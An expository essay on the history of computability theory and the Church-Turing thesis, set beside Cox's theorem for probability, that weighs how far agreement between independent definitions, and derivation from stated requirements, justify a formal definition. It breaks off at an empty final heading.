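# How convergence and derivation arguments justify formal definitions of informal concepts: computability and probability

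## What would it take for a formal definition to capture an informal concept?

An informal concept is one that people use before anyone has defined it exactly, such as "can be calculated by rule". Mathematicians and philosophers sometimes propose an exact mathematical definition, or formalisation, of such a concept. Two well-known cases date from the first half of the twentieth century. The Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions, formalises calculation by rule. The laws of probability, when philosophers apply them to degrees of belief, formalise reasonable confidence.

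It is not obvious how to argue that a formalisation of an informal concept is correct, because an ordinary proof relates exactly defined things and the informal concept has no exact definition. Two kinds of argument are common. A convergence argument (also called the argument by confluence, or the equivalence argument) starts from the fact that independent definitions of the concept turned out to be equivalent. The usual example is the case for Turing machines. A derivation argument starts from requirements that the concept seems to impose and proves that the formalisation follows from them. The usual example is Cox's theorem, a family of results according to which any measure of plausibility that meets certain requirements is a rescaled probability.

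### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann said that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find a method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some") is provable. Logicians already had such methods for two fragments of the system, and Hilbert and Ackermann expected one for the whole. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, working separately, showed that no such method exists. Hilbert and Ackermann removed the sentence expressing their expectation from the 1938 edition of their book.

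Proving that no method solves Hilbert's Entscheidungsproblem requires a definition of "method", because the proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. A positive answer would not have needed a definition, since someone could have written the method down for other logicians to try. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined methods in terms of machines and proved that no machine solves the problem. Hilbert had asked what mathematicians could settle by calculation, so the theorem bears on his question only if the machines can do everything that a calculating person can. Turing recognized this and argued separately that his computable numbers "include all numbers which could naturally be regarded as computable".

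The informal concept on Hilbert's side is that of an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one:

1. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each expressible in finitely many symbols.
2. If the person following it makes no mistakes, it yields the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
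4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The truth-table test is a standard example. It determines whether a formula that joins simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not" is a tautology. The table has one row for each way of making the simple sentences true or false, and each row shows whether the whole formula is then true. If it is true in every row, it is a tautology. "A or not A" needs two rows and is true in both. A clerk who didn't know what the symbols meant could do this. But with thirty simple sentences, the table has more than a billion rows, so the third condition has to include the words "in principle".

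Logicians usually restate such facts in terms of functions. For example, an effective method for recognising tautologies is an effective method for calculating the function whose value is 1 for every tautology and 0 for every other formula. This makes the informal concept easier to compare with a formalisation, since each now determines a set of functions. The set of things a concept or definition applies to is its extension, and two definitions with the same extension are extensionally equivalent.

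The four conditions are still not a formalisation. They leave "ingenuity" unexplained, as the same encyclopedia entry notes, and no one can prove a theorem about all methods that need no ingenuity until an exact term replaces that word.

### The easy direction and the hard direction

The claim that Turing's machines and effective methods match in extension divides into two claims, and they are very unequal in difficulty.

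The easy claim is that whatever a Turing machine computes is effectively calculable. A machine's program is a finite list of exact instructions, which a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow one symbol at a time without understanding them. This relies on the idealisation in the third condition, because some programs run for longer than any human life. Accepting that truth tables can be completed "in principle" requires the same idealisation.

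The hard claim is the converse, that every function calculable by an effective method is computable by a Turing machine. This is the Church-Turing thesis. A single function that people could calculate by rule but no Turing machine could compute would refute it. Nobody can establish it by checking effective methods one at a time, because there is no complete list of them. The decision problem also depends on the hard claim, since the easy one doesn't justify the step from "no machine decides provability" to "no effective method decides provability".

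Church proposed to *define* an effectively calculable function as a recursive one, or equivalently as one definable in his lambda calculus. Both formalisations are older than Turing's and pick out the same functions as his. Emil Post, a logician who published his own machine-like formalisation in 1936, objected that the identification was a working hypothesis, and that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Post was right, because although Church was free to give "effectively calculable" any meaning he liked, Hilbert's question was about the meaning it already had.

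### Credence and the laws of probability

Probability is a harder case to state because the word covers more than one informal concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, a person's degree of confidence in a claim, and a physical feature of things such as radium atoms that exists regardless of what anyone thinks. The concept at issue here is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, called credence, which is usually expressed on a scale from 0 to 1.

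For finitely many propositions the laws of probability are these:

1. P(A) is at least 0 for every proposition A.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

Credence in A on the supposition that B is true follows a further rule, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), when P(B) is above 0.

Suppose a woman is about to roll a die and has credence 1/6 in each face. By the third law, her credence in "odd" is 3/6, and so is her credence in "less than 4". Her credence in "odd or less than 4" is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 4/6. The 2/6 is subtracted because the faces 1 and 3 belong to both and would otherwise be counted twice. Her credence in a 1, given that the roll is odd, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. If she changed her credence in "odd or less than 4" to 5/6 and kept the rest, she would break the laws. The laws don't require her to start from 1/6 for each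 face. A man who thought the die was loaded could start from different credences and still obey the laws.

Probabilism is the view that a rational person's credences obey these laws. It is a claim about how people ought to believe, so evidence that real people often break the laws does not refute it. Obeying the laws is not enough to make someone rational, however. A man could be certain that the Earth is flat, adjust all his other credences to fit that certainty and the laws, and still be unreasonable. Probabilism therefore corresponds to the claim that was hard to establish for computability, that everything falling under the informal concept satisfies the formal definition. The converse, which was easy to establish for Turing machines, is probably false for probability.

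If a probability is a relative frequency, the laws of probability need very little argument, because they are close to arithmetic. A proportion is never negative or greater than 1, and the proportions of two groups with no members in common add up to the proportion of the combined group. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) points out that Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability its standard axioms in 1933, motivated them in this way. Degrees of belief don't automatically follow the laws. A person can be 70 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain, even though the laws require the two figures to add up to 100.

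In a 1946 article, the American physicist Richard Cox set out to derive the laws of probability from notions that appeal to common sense and are "independent of the notion of ensemble", an ensemble being the collection of instances in which one counts how often something happens. Cox (1961), *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, gives his reasons more fully in reply to the Victorian logician John Venn, who confined probability to cases with statistics behind them and doubted that the same laws could also govern testimony, memory and long chains of deduction. Cox used the example of Sir John Maundeville, who wrote in his *Travels* that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To believe this on Sir John's word, one has to think it probable that he was recalling and not inventing, that his memory was sound, and that he or his informants had really seen the Ark. Each step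 adds doubt, much as each further throw adds doubt to a run of luck at dice, but Maundeville's report doesn't belong to a series in which one could count successes. For Cox, a probability measures the assent that a proposition reasonably deserves on given evidence. If he is right, someone still has to show that reasonable assent obeys the laws of probability.

### Three standards for a formalisation

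Whether a formalisation "captures" a concept depends on how much one asks of it.

The least demanding standard is that the definition has the right extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes a weaker form of this standard, which requires that the definition have no actual counterexamples, from a stronger form, which requires that it have no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" meets only the weaker form, since someone else could have been the first President.

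A stricter standard requires the formalisation to express the right meaning. Water is H2O, and on a widely held view it could not have been anything else, but people used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing any chemistry. Two definitions can therefore have the same extension but different meanings. For functions of positive integers, Turing's thesis and Church's concern the same class, but Turing's is about computing machines and Church's is not.

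The remaining standard is usefulness, which lets a formal definition depart from the informal concept where this does no harm. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a concept in this way "explication". For example, set theorists define the ordered pair of x and y as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Mathematicians need two ordered pairs to be identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match, and this definition guarantees that. They do not mind that it also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is no part of what anyone meant by a pair.

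An argument can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. The negative answer to the decision problem only requires the definition of computability to have the right extension, and a proof that two definitions are equivalent could not establish more than that. The choice of standard matters more for credence. Few people hold beliefs to two decimal places, which is a serious objection to numerical credences if they are meant to explain what "fairly sure" means, but a minor one if they are meant to replace it.

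### The two arguments in outline

In *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, Chen (2026) reduces the convergence argument to a template in which the existence of many equivalences is evidence for some unspecified conclusion. When the conclusion is that a formalisation is correct, the argument runs as follows.

1. People working independently proposed several exact definitions of the same informal concept.
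2. Those definitions have the same extension.
3. When independent definitions of one concept have the same extension, that extension is probably the concept's own.
4. Therefore the shared extension is probably that of the informal concept.

For computability, the first premise is a matter of history and the second is a theorem, so the argument depends mainly on the third. Suppose there were an effective method for some function that no Turing machine computes. The proofs that Turing's definition agrees with Church's would still be valid, but all the definitions would be too narrow. So the theorem cannot settle the matter without some reason to think that independent attempts would not all leave out the same functions. There is also more than one way to fill Chen's gap. Church held that the equivalence of two such different definitions strengthened the case that they were as general as the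 usual understanding of calculability allows. Stephen Kleene, Church's student, concluded in 1952 that the class of functions was "fundamental". That is a different conclusion, since a class could be fundamental to mathematics without being the one people had in mind.

The derivation argument has a different shape.

1. Whatever falls under the informal concept meets certain requirements.
2. Whatever meets those requirements satisfies the formalisation, apart from the choice of scale.
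3. Therefore whatever falls under the informal concept satisfies the formalisation, apart from the choice of scale.

The clause about scale is there because Cox's theorem shows only that credences are isomorphic to a probability, meaning that a one-to-one change of scale turns them into one. Cox compares the choice of scale to the way a builder can give the steepness of a staircase as an angle or as the ratio of rise to run.

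This argument is deductively valid, and its second premise is a theorem if the proof is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first premise. In Cox's case, that premise includes at least three requirements: degrees of belief are real numbers; the degree of belief in a proposition fixes the degree of belief in its negation; and the degree of belief in "A and B" depends only on the degree of belief in A and the degree of belief in B given A. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, finds the second and third very reasonable for anyone who grants the first. But the first is strong, because it implies that a person always believes one of any two propositions at least as much as the other. Some measures meet all three requirements and are not rescaled probabilities, so the theorem needs further requirements, and Halpern judges the available ones "rather strong and, arguably,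 not natural".

The first premise also requires a translation, because people state what they expect of reasonable belief in ordinary words and a proof needs equations. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who built a philosophy of statistics on Cox's theorem, asked among other things for "qualitative correspondence with common sense" and for consistency with true-false logic. Terenin and Draper turn the demand for consistency with logic into several axioms. One is that the probability of a proposition determines the probability of its negation, on the ground that every proposition has exactly one negation. A reader could accept the demand and still doubt the axiom. Someone who has heard no evidence either way about a stranger's guilt may want to give little credence to "guilty" and little to "not guilty", and it is not clear that this violates logic. Each exact requirement is itself a formalisation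 of an informal one, so it needs its own justification.

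## How were three definitions of computability shown to agree?

The convergence argument relies on an equivalence theorem that first covered three definitions of computability: Turing's machines, Church and Kleene's lambda calculus, and the general recursive functions, which Kurt Gödel defined after a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. The three look very different, as working out 2 + 1 in each shows.

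### Turing machines: strokes on a tape

Turing compared a person calculating a number to a machine that can be in only finitely many conditions, now usually called states. A paper tape runs through the machine. Each square of the tape is blank or holds one symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. Its next step depends only on its state and the scanned square. It can print or erase a symbol there, move one square left or right, and change its state. Its whole program is a table that lists what it does in each case.

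To add two positive integers, write each as a row of strokes and leave one blank square between the rows. For 2 + 1 the tape holds two strokes, a blank and one more stroke. The machine starts in state A on the leftmost stroke and follows this table:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | move right | A |
| A | blank | print a stroke, move right | B |
| B | stroke | move right | B |
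| B | blank | move left | C |
| C | stroke | erase it | stop |

In state A the machine passes over the first two strokes and fills the gap. In state B it runs to the end of the strokes. In state C it erases the last stroke, because filling the gap added an extra one. It stops after six steps with three strokes on the tape. The same five lines add any two positive integers.

Turing's machines print an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and Turing read the values of a function from the lengths of the runs of 1s between the 0s. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalls doubting that this was the easiest way to compute functions of whole numbers. In lectures in 1941, he instead used rows of strokes and machines that stop when they have computed the answer.

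### The lambda calculus: substitution

The lambda calculus consists only of expressions and rules for substituting one into another, with no tape or states. Its notation distinguishes a function from its values. The expression "x² + 1" can mean either a number that depends on x or the function that takes x to that number. Church wrote λx.(x² + 1) for the function. Applying it to 3 means putting 3 in place of x, which gives 10.

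The pure calculus has no symbols for squares or even for numbers. Its expressions are of three kinds:

1. a variable, such as x;
2. λx.P, the function of x whose value is P, where P is an expression that contains x;
3. F(A), the result of applying F to A.

To calculate, one replaces (λx.P)(A) by P with A in place of x, a step called a reduction. An expression that cannot be reduced further is in normal form and serves as the output.

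Applying a function sometimes requires renaming variables first. *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus* (Rosser, 1984) gives the example of λx.λy.(x + y), which is addition with the inputs taken one at a time. Applying it to y without renaming would produce λy.(y + y), which doubles a number instead of adding y to it.

Church represented a positive integer n by the operation of doing something n times:

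- 1 is λf.λx.f(x)
- 2 is λf.λx.f(f(x))
- 3 is λf.λx.f(f(f(x)))

The successor function S, defined as λn.λf.λx.f(n(f)(x)), adds 1 by applying f one more time. Applying S n times to m adds n to m, so addition is λm.λn.n(S)(m).

1. 2 + 1 reduces to 1(S)(2).
2. This reduces to S(2), because the numeral 1 applies S once.
3. S(2) reduces to λf.λx.f(2(f)(x)).
4. The part 2(f)(x) reduces to f(f(x)), which leaves λf.λx.f(f(f(x))), the numeral 3.

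Many expressions can be reduced at several places, and the method works only if the choice doesn't change the answer. Church and his student J. Barkley Rosser proved that if an expression reduces to two different expressions, both of those can be reduced to a common one. An expression therefore has at most one normal form, apart from the names of its variables. A function f of positive integers is λ-definable if there is an expression F such that, for every n, F applied to the numeral for n reduces to the numeral for f(n).

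### General recursive functions: equations

Mathematicians had been defining functions by equations since the nineteenth century. If S(x) again stands for the number after x, two equations define addition:

- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The number 1 is S(0), and 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules allow new equations to follow from old ones. One may put a numeral in place of a variable throughout an equation, and one may replace one side of an established equation by the other. For 2 + 1:

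1. S(S(0)) + S(0) = S(S(S(0)) + 0), from the lower equation with S(S(0)) for x and 0 for y.
2. S(S(0)) + 0 = S(S(0)), from the upper equation.
3. S(S(0)) + S(0) = S(S(S(0))), by replacement. This is 2 + 1 = 3.

In primitive recursion, each value of a function is computed from the value for the previous number, as in addition. This pattern excludes some computable functions. In 1928 Ackermann published a proof that a function defined by recursion on two variables at once is not primitive recursive. Gödel therefore allowed any finite set of equations, provided that the rules yield exactly one value for every input. Functions defined this way are called general recursive.

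*An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church, 1936) discusses a difficulty with this proviso in a footnote. The method finds a value by deriving equations until the right one appears. A sceptic could object that the method is not effective unless there is a constructive proof that the right equation will appear. Church replied that the sceptic should then read "there exists" in the definition constructively too, and he left the reader to decide what counts as constructive.

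### A circle of simulations

Comparing each pair of definitions in both directions would take six proofs, but three are enough if they form a circle. The first shows that a Turing machine can compute every λ-definable function, the second that every function a Turing machine computes is general recursive, and the third that every general recursive function is λ-definable. The original proofs were less direct but used the same ideas.

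A Turing machine can compute any function that the lambda calculus can define. Suppose an expression F defines the function. To find the value at n, the machine writes down F applied to the numeral for n, works through all the expressions into which the rules can convert it, and compares each one with the numerals. A machine table can direct these conversions because they consist of copying and replacing symbols. Since the function has a value at n, the right numeral eventually appears. Turing's appendix uses this method for functions whose only values are 0 and 1, so the machine has just two numerals to look for.

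**From machines to recursive functions.** Recursive functions apply only to numbers, so this step needs a code that turns the workings of a machine into numbers. Gödel had used such a code in 1931. For example, the list (3, 1, 2) becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. One can recover the list from 600 because a number has only one prime factorisation. A machine's configuration at a given moment is a finite list of its state, its position and the symbols on the tape, so a single number can code it. A complete calculation is a finite list of configurations, so a single number can code that too.

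Kleene's normal form theorem uses these codes. It puts every computable function f into the form

f(x) = U(the least y such that T(e, x, y)).

Here e is the code of the machine's table and x is the input. T(e, x, y) is the condition that y codes a calculation which starts correctly from x, follows the table at every step and stops. U extracts the answer from the last configuration. Both T and U are primitive recursive, so once y is given, the time needed to compute them can be bounded in advance. Only the search for y is open-ended. Kleene stated the theorem for sets of equations, where y codes a derivation instead of a machine's calculation, and noted that the same method works for Turing machines and the lambda calculus.

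**From recursive functions to the lambda calculus.** Since every general recursive function has a normal form, the lambda calculus only has to express primitive recursion and search. It can express primitive recursion with pairs. For example, a factorial calculation starts with the pair (1, 1) and repeatedly turns (k, v) into (k + 1, k × v). Three steps give (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 6), and 6 is 3 factorial. The Church numeral for n applies a function n times, so it can repeat this step as often as needed.

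The number of steps in a search isn't fixed in advance, so a search needs an expression that keeps producing new copies of itself. For any expression F, let W be λx.F(x(x)). Then W(W) reduces to F(W(W)), which contains W(W). Logicians call W(W) a fixed point of F. To search for a number that passes a test, one chooses F so that W(W), applied to a number k, returns k if k passes and otherwise applies W(W) to k + 1. Kleene's own search expression was called the "perpetual motion function" because the reductions never end if no number passes the test.

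### From 1932 to 1936

The lambda calculus began as notation in Church's system of postulates for the whole of logic, not as an attempt to define computability. Church was lecturing on the system at Princeton in the autumn of 1931, and in January 1932 Kleene began a thesis on developing arithmetic within it. According to *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, one motive was to reproduce Gödel's incompleteness theorem in the system.

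Kleene soon had trouble defining the predecessor function, which takes n + 1 back to n. This is easy for a machine with a tape, which only has to erase a stroke. But a Church numeral repeats an operation n times, and it is hard to see how to make it do so n − 1 times. Kleene found different numerals that removed the problem, but Church rejected them because he had chosen his own to suit definitions by induction.

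Kleene found the solution in a dentist's office in late January or early February. He started from the triple (1, 1, 1) and repeatedly turned (a, b, c) into (b, c, c + 1), which gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5). The first members of these triples are 1, 1, 2 and 3, which are the predecessors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 if 1 counts as its own predecessor. When Kleene showed Church the result, Church said he had just about convinced himself that the predecessor function was not λ-definable.

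Over the following months they thought of one calculable function after another, and Kleene found a lambda expression for each. Church then proposed that the λ-definable functions are *all* the effectively calculable ones. Kleene tried to refute this with a diagonal argument. Given a list of the λ-definable functions, he could define a new function whose value at n is 1 more than the value of the nth function at n. The new function differs from every function on the list, so if people could calculate it by rule, Church would be wrong. But they would need a rule for making the list, and none exists, because no rule picks out exactly the expressions that yield a value for every n. Kleene became a supporter of the proposal overnight.

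In the spring of 1934, Kleene and Rosser showed that Church's larger system was inconsistent, so every sentence in it was provable. Kleene rewrote his thesis to separate the lambda calculus from the rest of the system.

Gödel, who had come to Princeton in autumn 1933, thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel proposed any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that λ-definability included it. Gödel presented the general recursive functions in lectures in spring 1934. Herbrand had suggested in a 1931 letter that a function is recursive if it is the only solution to a set of equations. Gödel also required that the rules derive each value from the equations, since a set of equations can have a single solution that nobody can calculate from it. He did not claim that his definition included every calculable function,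 and in 1965 he wrote that at the time of the lectures he was "not at all convinced" that his concept covered all possible recursions. In Kleene's account, Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after reading Turing's analysis of a human calculator.

Church gives theorems that every recursive function of positive integers is λ-definable and that every λ-definable function of positive integers is recursive. Kleene was the first to obtain the first theorem in that form, and he and Church found the second independently at about the same time.

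Turing learned of the Princeton work just as he was ready to send off his own paper. He added an appendix, dated 28 August 1936, that outlines a proof that his computable sequences are the λ-definable ones. His *Computability and λ-definability* (1937) gives the proof in detail, which connected his machines to both earlier definitions.

*Finite Combinatory Processes* (Post, 1936), published that September, describes a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or clears them according to fixed directions. Post knew of Church's work but had not seen Turing's paper. He offered no proof of equivalence, but he correctly expected his formulation "to turn out to be logically equivalent to recursiveness" (quoted in Chen).

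Later definitions all yield the same functions. They include Post's canonical systems (1943), Andrei Markov's algorithms (1951), Raymond Smullyan's elementary formal systems (1961), and John Shepherdson and Howard Sturgis's register machines (1963). Not all of them took a new approach, though. Kleene describes both Markov's system and Smullyan's as akin to Post's.

### Same functions, different methods

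The theorem shows only that the three definitions include the same functions of positive integers. A function here is just a pairing of inputs with outputs, so very different methods can compute the same one. The theorem does not imply that the three formalisms use the same algorithms, or that a calculation takes about as long in one as in another.

The normal form shows how large the difference in time can be. The machine above passes through seven configurations, including the starting one, when it adds 2 and 1. If we give these the code numbers 1 to 7 in order, the code for the whole calculation is 2¹ × 3² × 5³ × 7⁴ × 11⁵ × 13⁶ × 17⁷, which is more than 10²⁷. Kleene's search would try every smaller number before reaching it. Faster simulations exist, but the proof that the functions are the same doesn't depend on them.

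### Honest and dishonest codings

To say that the three formalisms compute the same functions, one first has to decide which object in each stands for which number, because none of them operates on numbers themselves. The machine works on strokes, the lambda calculus on expressions such as λf.λx.f(f(x)), and the recursion equations on terms such as S(S(0)).

The way numbers are encoded can affect what a formalism can compute. Suppose a machine has only two counters and can add 1 to either, subtract 1 from it or check whether it is zero. It cannot square a number n if one enters n directly in a counter. But the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proved that it can compute every computable function if one enters n as 2ⁿ and reads the answer in the same way.

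A coding can also contain the answer to a problem. Boker and Dershowitz give an example in *Honest Computability and Complexity* using graphs, which are points (nodes) with lines (edges) joining some of them. A Hamiltonian path is a route along the edges that visits every node exactly once, and finding one is usually hard. Suppose that whoever writes down a graph must list its nodes in the order of a Hamiltonian path whenever one exists. Anyone can then find out whether the graph has such a path by checking whether an edge joins each node on the list to the next. This is quick only because the person who wrote the list had already solved the problem.

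The same trick can make an unsolvable problem look easy. No effective method can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine, started on a blank tape, will ever stop. But if we give odd numbers to the machines that stop and even numbers to the rest, we can tell whether a machine stops from the last digit of its number.

Requiring the coding itself to be calculable by rule would be circular, because the definitions are supposed to make that concept exact. Boker and Dershowitz instead propose that a coding is honest only if the basic operations that build the objects, and the test of whether two objects are equal, are computable under it. For graphs, the operations include adding a node and adding an edge. The Hamiltonian coding makes these much harder, because adding one edge can create a Hamiltonian path, which one would then have to find in order to rewrite the list. The odd-and-even coding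 also fails, because going from the code for one machine to the code for the next in the standard list would require knowing whether the next machine stops.

For positive integers, the basic operations are naming 1 and adding 1. If a Turing machine can do both under some coding, it can encode any number by starting with the code of 1 and adding 1 repeatedly, and it can decode by searching through these codes. Any function it computes through the coding is therefore computable without the coding. Strokes, Church numerals and terms built from S all meet this condition, since a machine can add 1 by adding a stroke, applying Church's successor expression or writing one more S in front. So the agreement between the three definitions does not result from how they represent numbers.

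### Is mutual simulation enough?

Jay and Vergara (2014), in *Confusion in the Church-Turing Thesis*, object that logicians often take the theorem to cover more than numbers. They construct an argument that looks sound and has a false conclusion:

1. Every function that one would naturally regard as computable is computable by a Turing machine.
2. The functions computable by Turing machines are the λ-definable ones.
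3. Therefore every function that one would naturally regard as computable is λ-definable.
4. Therefore some lambda expression can tell whether two given lambda expressions in normal form are the same.

A clerk or a Turing machine could do what the last line describes by comparing the two expressions symbol by symbol. No lambda expression can do this, because lambda expressions can apply their input to other things but cannot examine how it is written.

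This is easy to check in a close relative of the lambda calculus that has two basic operations, K and S (here S is not the successor function). K(a)(b) reduces to a, and S(a)(b)(c) reduces to a(c)(b(c)). The expressions S(K)(K) and S(K)(S) are different and neither reduces further, yet each returns any input x unchanged. Both translate into the lambda expression λx.x, so no expression of the calculus can distinguish them.

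The mistake is in the second line, which Turing proved only for functions of numbers, not for functions of expressions. For expressions, the two formalisms can only simulate each other. A Turing machine can simulate the lambda calculus directly, but the lambda calculus can simulate the machine's comparison of two expressions only after someone replaces them with their code numbers, which it cannot do itself. Jay and Vergara therefore propose a stricter standard, under which two formalisms are equivalent only if each can simulate the other and can compute the effect of translating its own objects into the other formalism and back. Any formalism that meets this standard in relation to the recursive functions can test its own objects for equality. The lambda calculus, taken as operating on expressions, cannot do this, so it does not meet the standard.

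This is a fair correction to the common claim that the lambda calculus and Turing machines "can do the same things", and it matters for programming languages in which programs take other programs as inputs. It doesn't affect the theorem about numbers, which Jay and Vergara accept. It also doesn't affect the negative answer to Hilbert's decision problem, because a person can follow rules to convert any formula of first-order logic into its code number and back. An effective method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also give a method for calculating a function of numbers.

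## Why should agreement count as evidence that a definition is correct?

The equivalence theorem supports the Church-Turing thesis only if the definitions would have been unlikely to agree had they been wrong.

### What Church, Kleene and Gödel claimed

In 1936, Church offered the equivalence of two "equally natural" definitions only as an addition to his other reasons for thinking them general enough. Those reasons concerned calculation within a system of logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis calls them "not wholly convincing".

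By 1952 Kleene had more definitions to cite, including Turing's machines, Post's canonical systems and a definition of Gödel's based on what one can derive in a formal system. He also distinguished agreement between widely different notions from agreement between versions of the same notion, such as variants of the lambda calculus. Chen points out that Kleene listed agreement between versions separately, as evidence "of less weight".

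In a 1946 lecture at Princeton, Gödel said that Turing's concept was important largely because it gave "an absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", meaning one that does not depend on the choice of formalism. Provability does depend on the formalism, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent system for arithmetic whose axioms an algorithm can list leaves some sentences undecided, and a stronger system can prove some of these. Definability similarly depends on the language. But stronger systems do not add computable functions, because a single system is enough to specify all of them, as Gödel had noted in 1936.

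The agreement between definitions is a reason to think that the class of computable functions does not depend on a particular notation, but not yet a reason to think that the class contains everything people can calculate by rule.

### Agreement between definitions and success with examples

The inductive argument for the thesis is that every calculable function anyone has examined has turned out to be Turing-computable. Turing offered such evidence in 1936 by proving that his machines can compute the digits of π and e, the real roots of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, and the real zeros of the Bessel functions. Kleene added that every known way of building new calculable functions from old ones corresponds to a way of building new machines from old ones.

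The inductive argument needs only one definition. Church and Kleene were already relying on it in 1932, when they had no rival definition to compare. Popular accounts often merge it with the convergence argument. For example, Arbital's *Church-Turing thesis*, an online explainer, lists the equivalence of Turing machines and the lambda calculus under the inductive argument and calls this equivalence "massive evidence" for both.

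The two arguments have different weaknesses. The inductive argument tests a definition against the informal concept, since people could tell that the digits of π were calculable long before they had heard of Turing machines. But it covers only functions that someone has thought of. Robin Gandy, a logician and Turing's student, objected that some genius might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation". An equivalence proof covers every function, including those nobody has considered, but it doesn't test a definition against the informal concept.

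### How likely is a shared mistake?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the convergence argument depends on. Suppose that each of two definitions has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and that whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. There are three possibilities:

- Both are right (25 per cent). They then agree.
- Exactly one is right (50 per cent). They then disagree.
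- Both are wrong (25 per cent). They then agree only if they are wrong in the same way.

Suppose two definitions each have a 50 per cent chance of being right, independently of each other. The chance that both are right is then 0.25, and so is the chance that both are wrong. If two wrong definitions would coincide 2 per cent of the time, the chance of agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.255. If the definitions agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.25 / 0.255, or about 98 per cent. But if a shared bias makes wrong definitions coincide 80 per cent of the time, the chance is only 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.20), or about 56 per cent, which is hardly better than the original 50 per cent.

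Adding more definitions may or may not help. The table extends the example to ten definitions, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right.

| If the definitions are wrong | Chance they are right if two agree | Chance they are right if ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each further one has a 2% chance of matching the first | 98% | almost 100% |
| Each further one has an 80% chance of matching the first | 56% | 88% |
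| There is an 80% chance that a single bias makes them all match, and otherwise they do not | 56% | 56% |

In the last row, the eight extra definitions add no evidence, because a bias that affects two of the authors affects all ten. Even in the middle row, ten definitions provide less evidence than two in the top row. A long list of equivalent definitions is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the definitions differ enough to be wrong in different ways.

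The confidence that agreement justifies also depends on how likely each definition seemed beforehand. A sceptic who gives each definition a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise that to only about 38 per cent when two agree, even if two wrong definitions would agree just 2 per cent of the time.

The logician Georg Kreisel raised the problem of bias in 1965, when he asked of the equivalence proofs, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" In 1990 Elliott Mendelson, also a logician, called the argument from agreement "not conclusive", since all the definitions might capture a concept that is related to effective computability but not identical with it. The computer scientists Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich called the argument "weak" in 2008. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), by contrast, describes the agreement as a "forceful argument" for the thesis, while *Feasibilism,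 Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) ranks it far below arguments that start from an analysis of calculation itself.

Kreisel's question shows that the equivalence proofs cannot rule out a systematic error, not that there was one. Evidence against such an error has to come from somewhere else, such as the history of the definitions or attempts to refute them.

### How independent were the authors?

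Church, Kleene and Rosser were one group, so their work on the lambda calculus counts as one attempt. Gödel's recursive functions had a different origin, and he had no wish to confirm Church's proposal, which he had rejected. But he presented his definition in Princeton, where, Kleene recalled, people asked whether it was equivalent to λ-definability. Post already knew that Church's two definitions agreed when he published his own.

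Turing's definition has the best claim to independence. He had finished his analysis before he learned of the Princeton work, and he started from what a clerk does with pencil and paper rather than from equations or substitution. The agreement between his machines and λ-definability is therefore stronger evidence than most of the later additions to the list.

Even Turing and Church shared the aim of settling Hilbert's decision problem, which Gödel, Herbrand and Post had also worked on. A common aim is not a bias in itself, because two people can only define the same concept independently if both are trying to define it. A shared assumption is also harmless if it belongs to the concept. For example, all the definitions require finite instructions, but so does the informal concept of an effective method. The danger is that everyone may have adopted, out of habit, a restriction that the concept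 does not impose.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if the definitions were selected for it. Church and Post had both expected their definitions to be equivalent to others, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* says that the logicians discovered this "to their surprise." People who expect a new definition to match the old ones may repair or abandon it if it doesn't. In a 1935 abstract, Church wrote that other plausible definitions had turned out "either equivalent to or weaker than" recursiveness. Textbook lists now mostly omit the weaker ones, which makes the agreement look more uniform than it was.

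But this selection works in only one direction. A Turing machine's program is itself an effective method, so Turing's definition can be wrong only by being too narrow. A definition broader than Turing's that a clerk could still follow by rule would have refuted the thesis and made its author famous, so nobody had a reason to suppress one. Nobody has found one since 1936, and that is better evidence that Turing's definition is correct than the number of equivalent definitions.

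### A class that was too narrow

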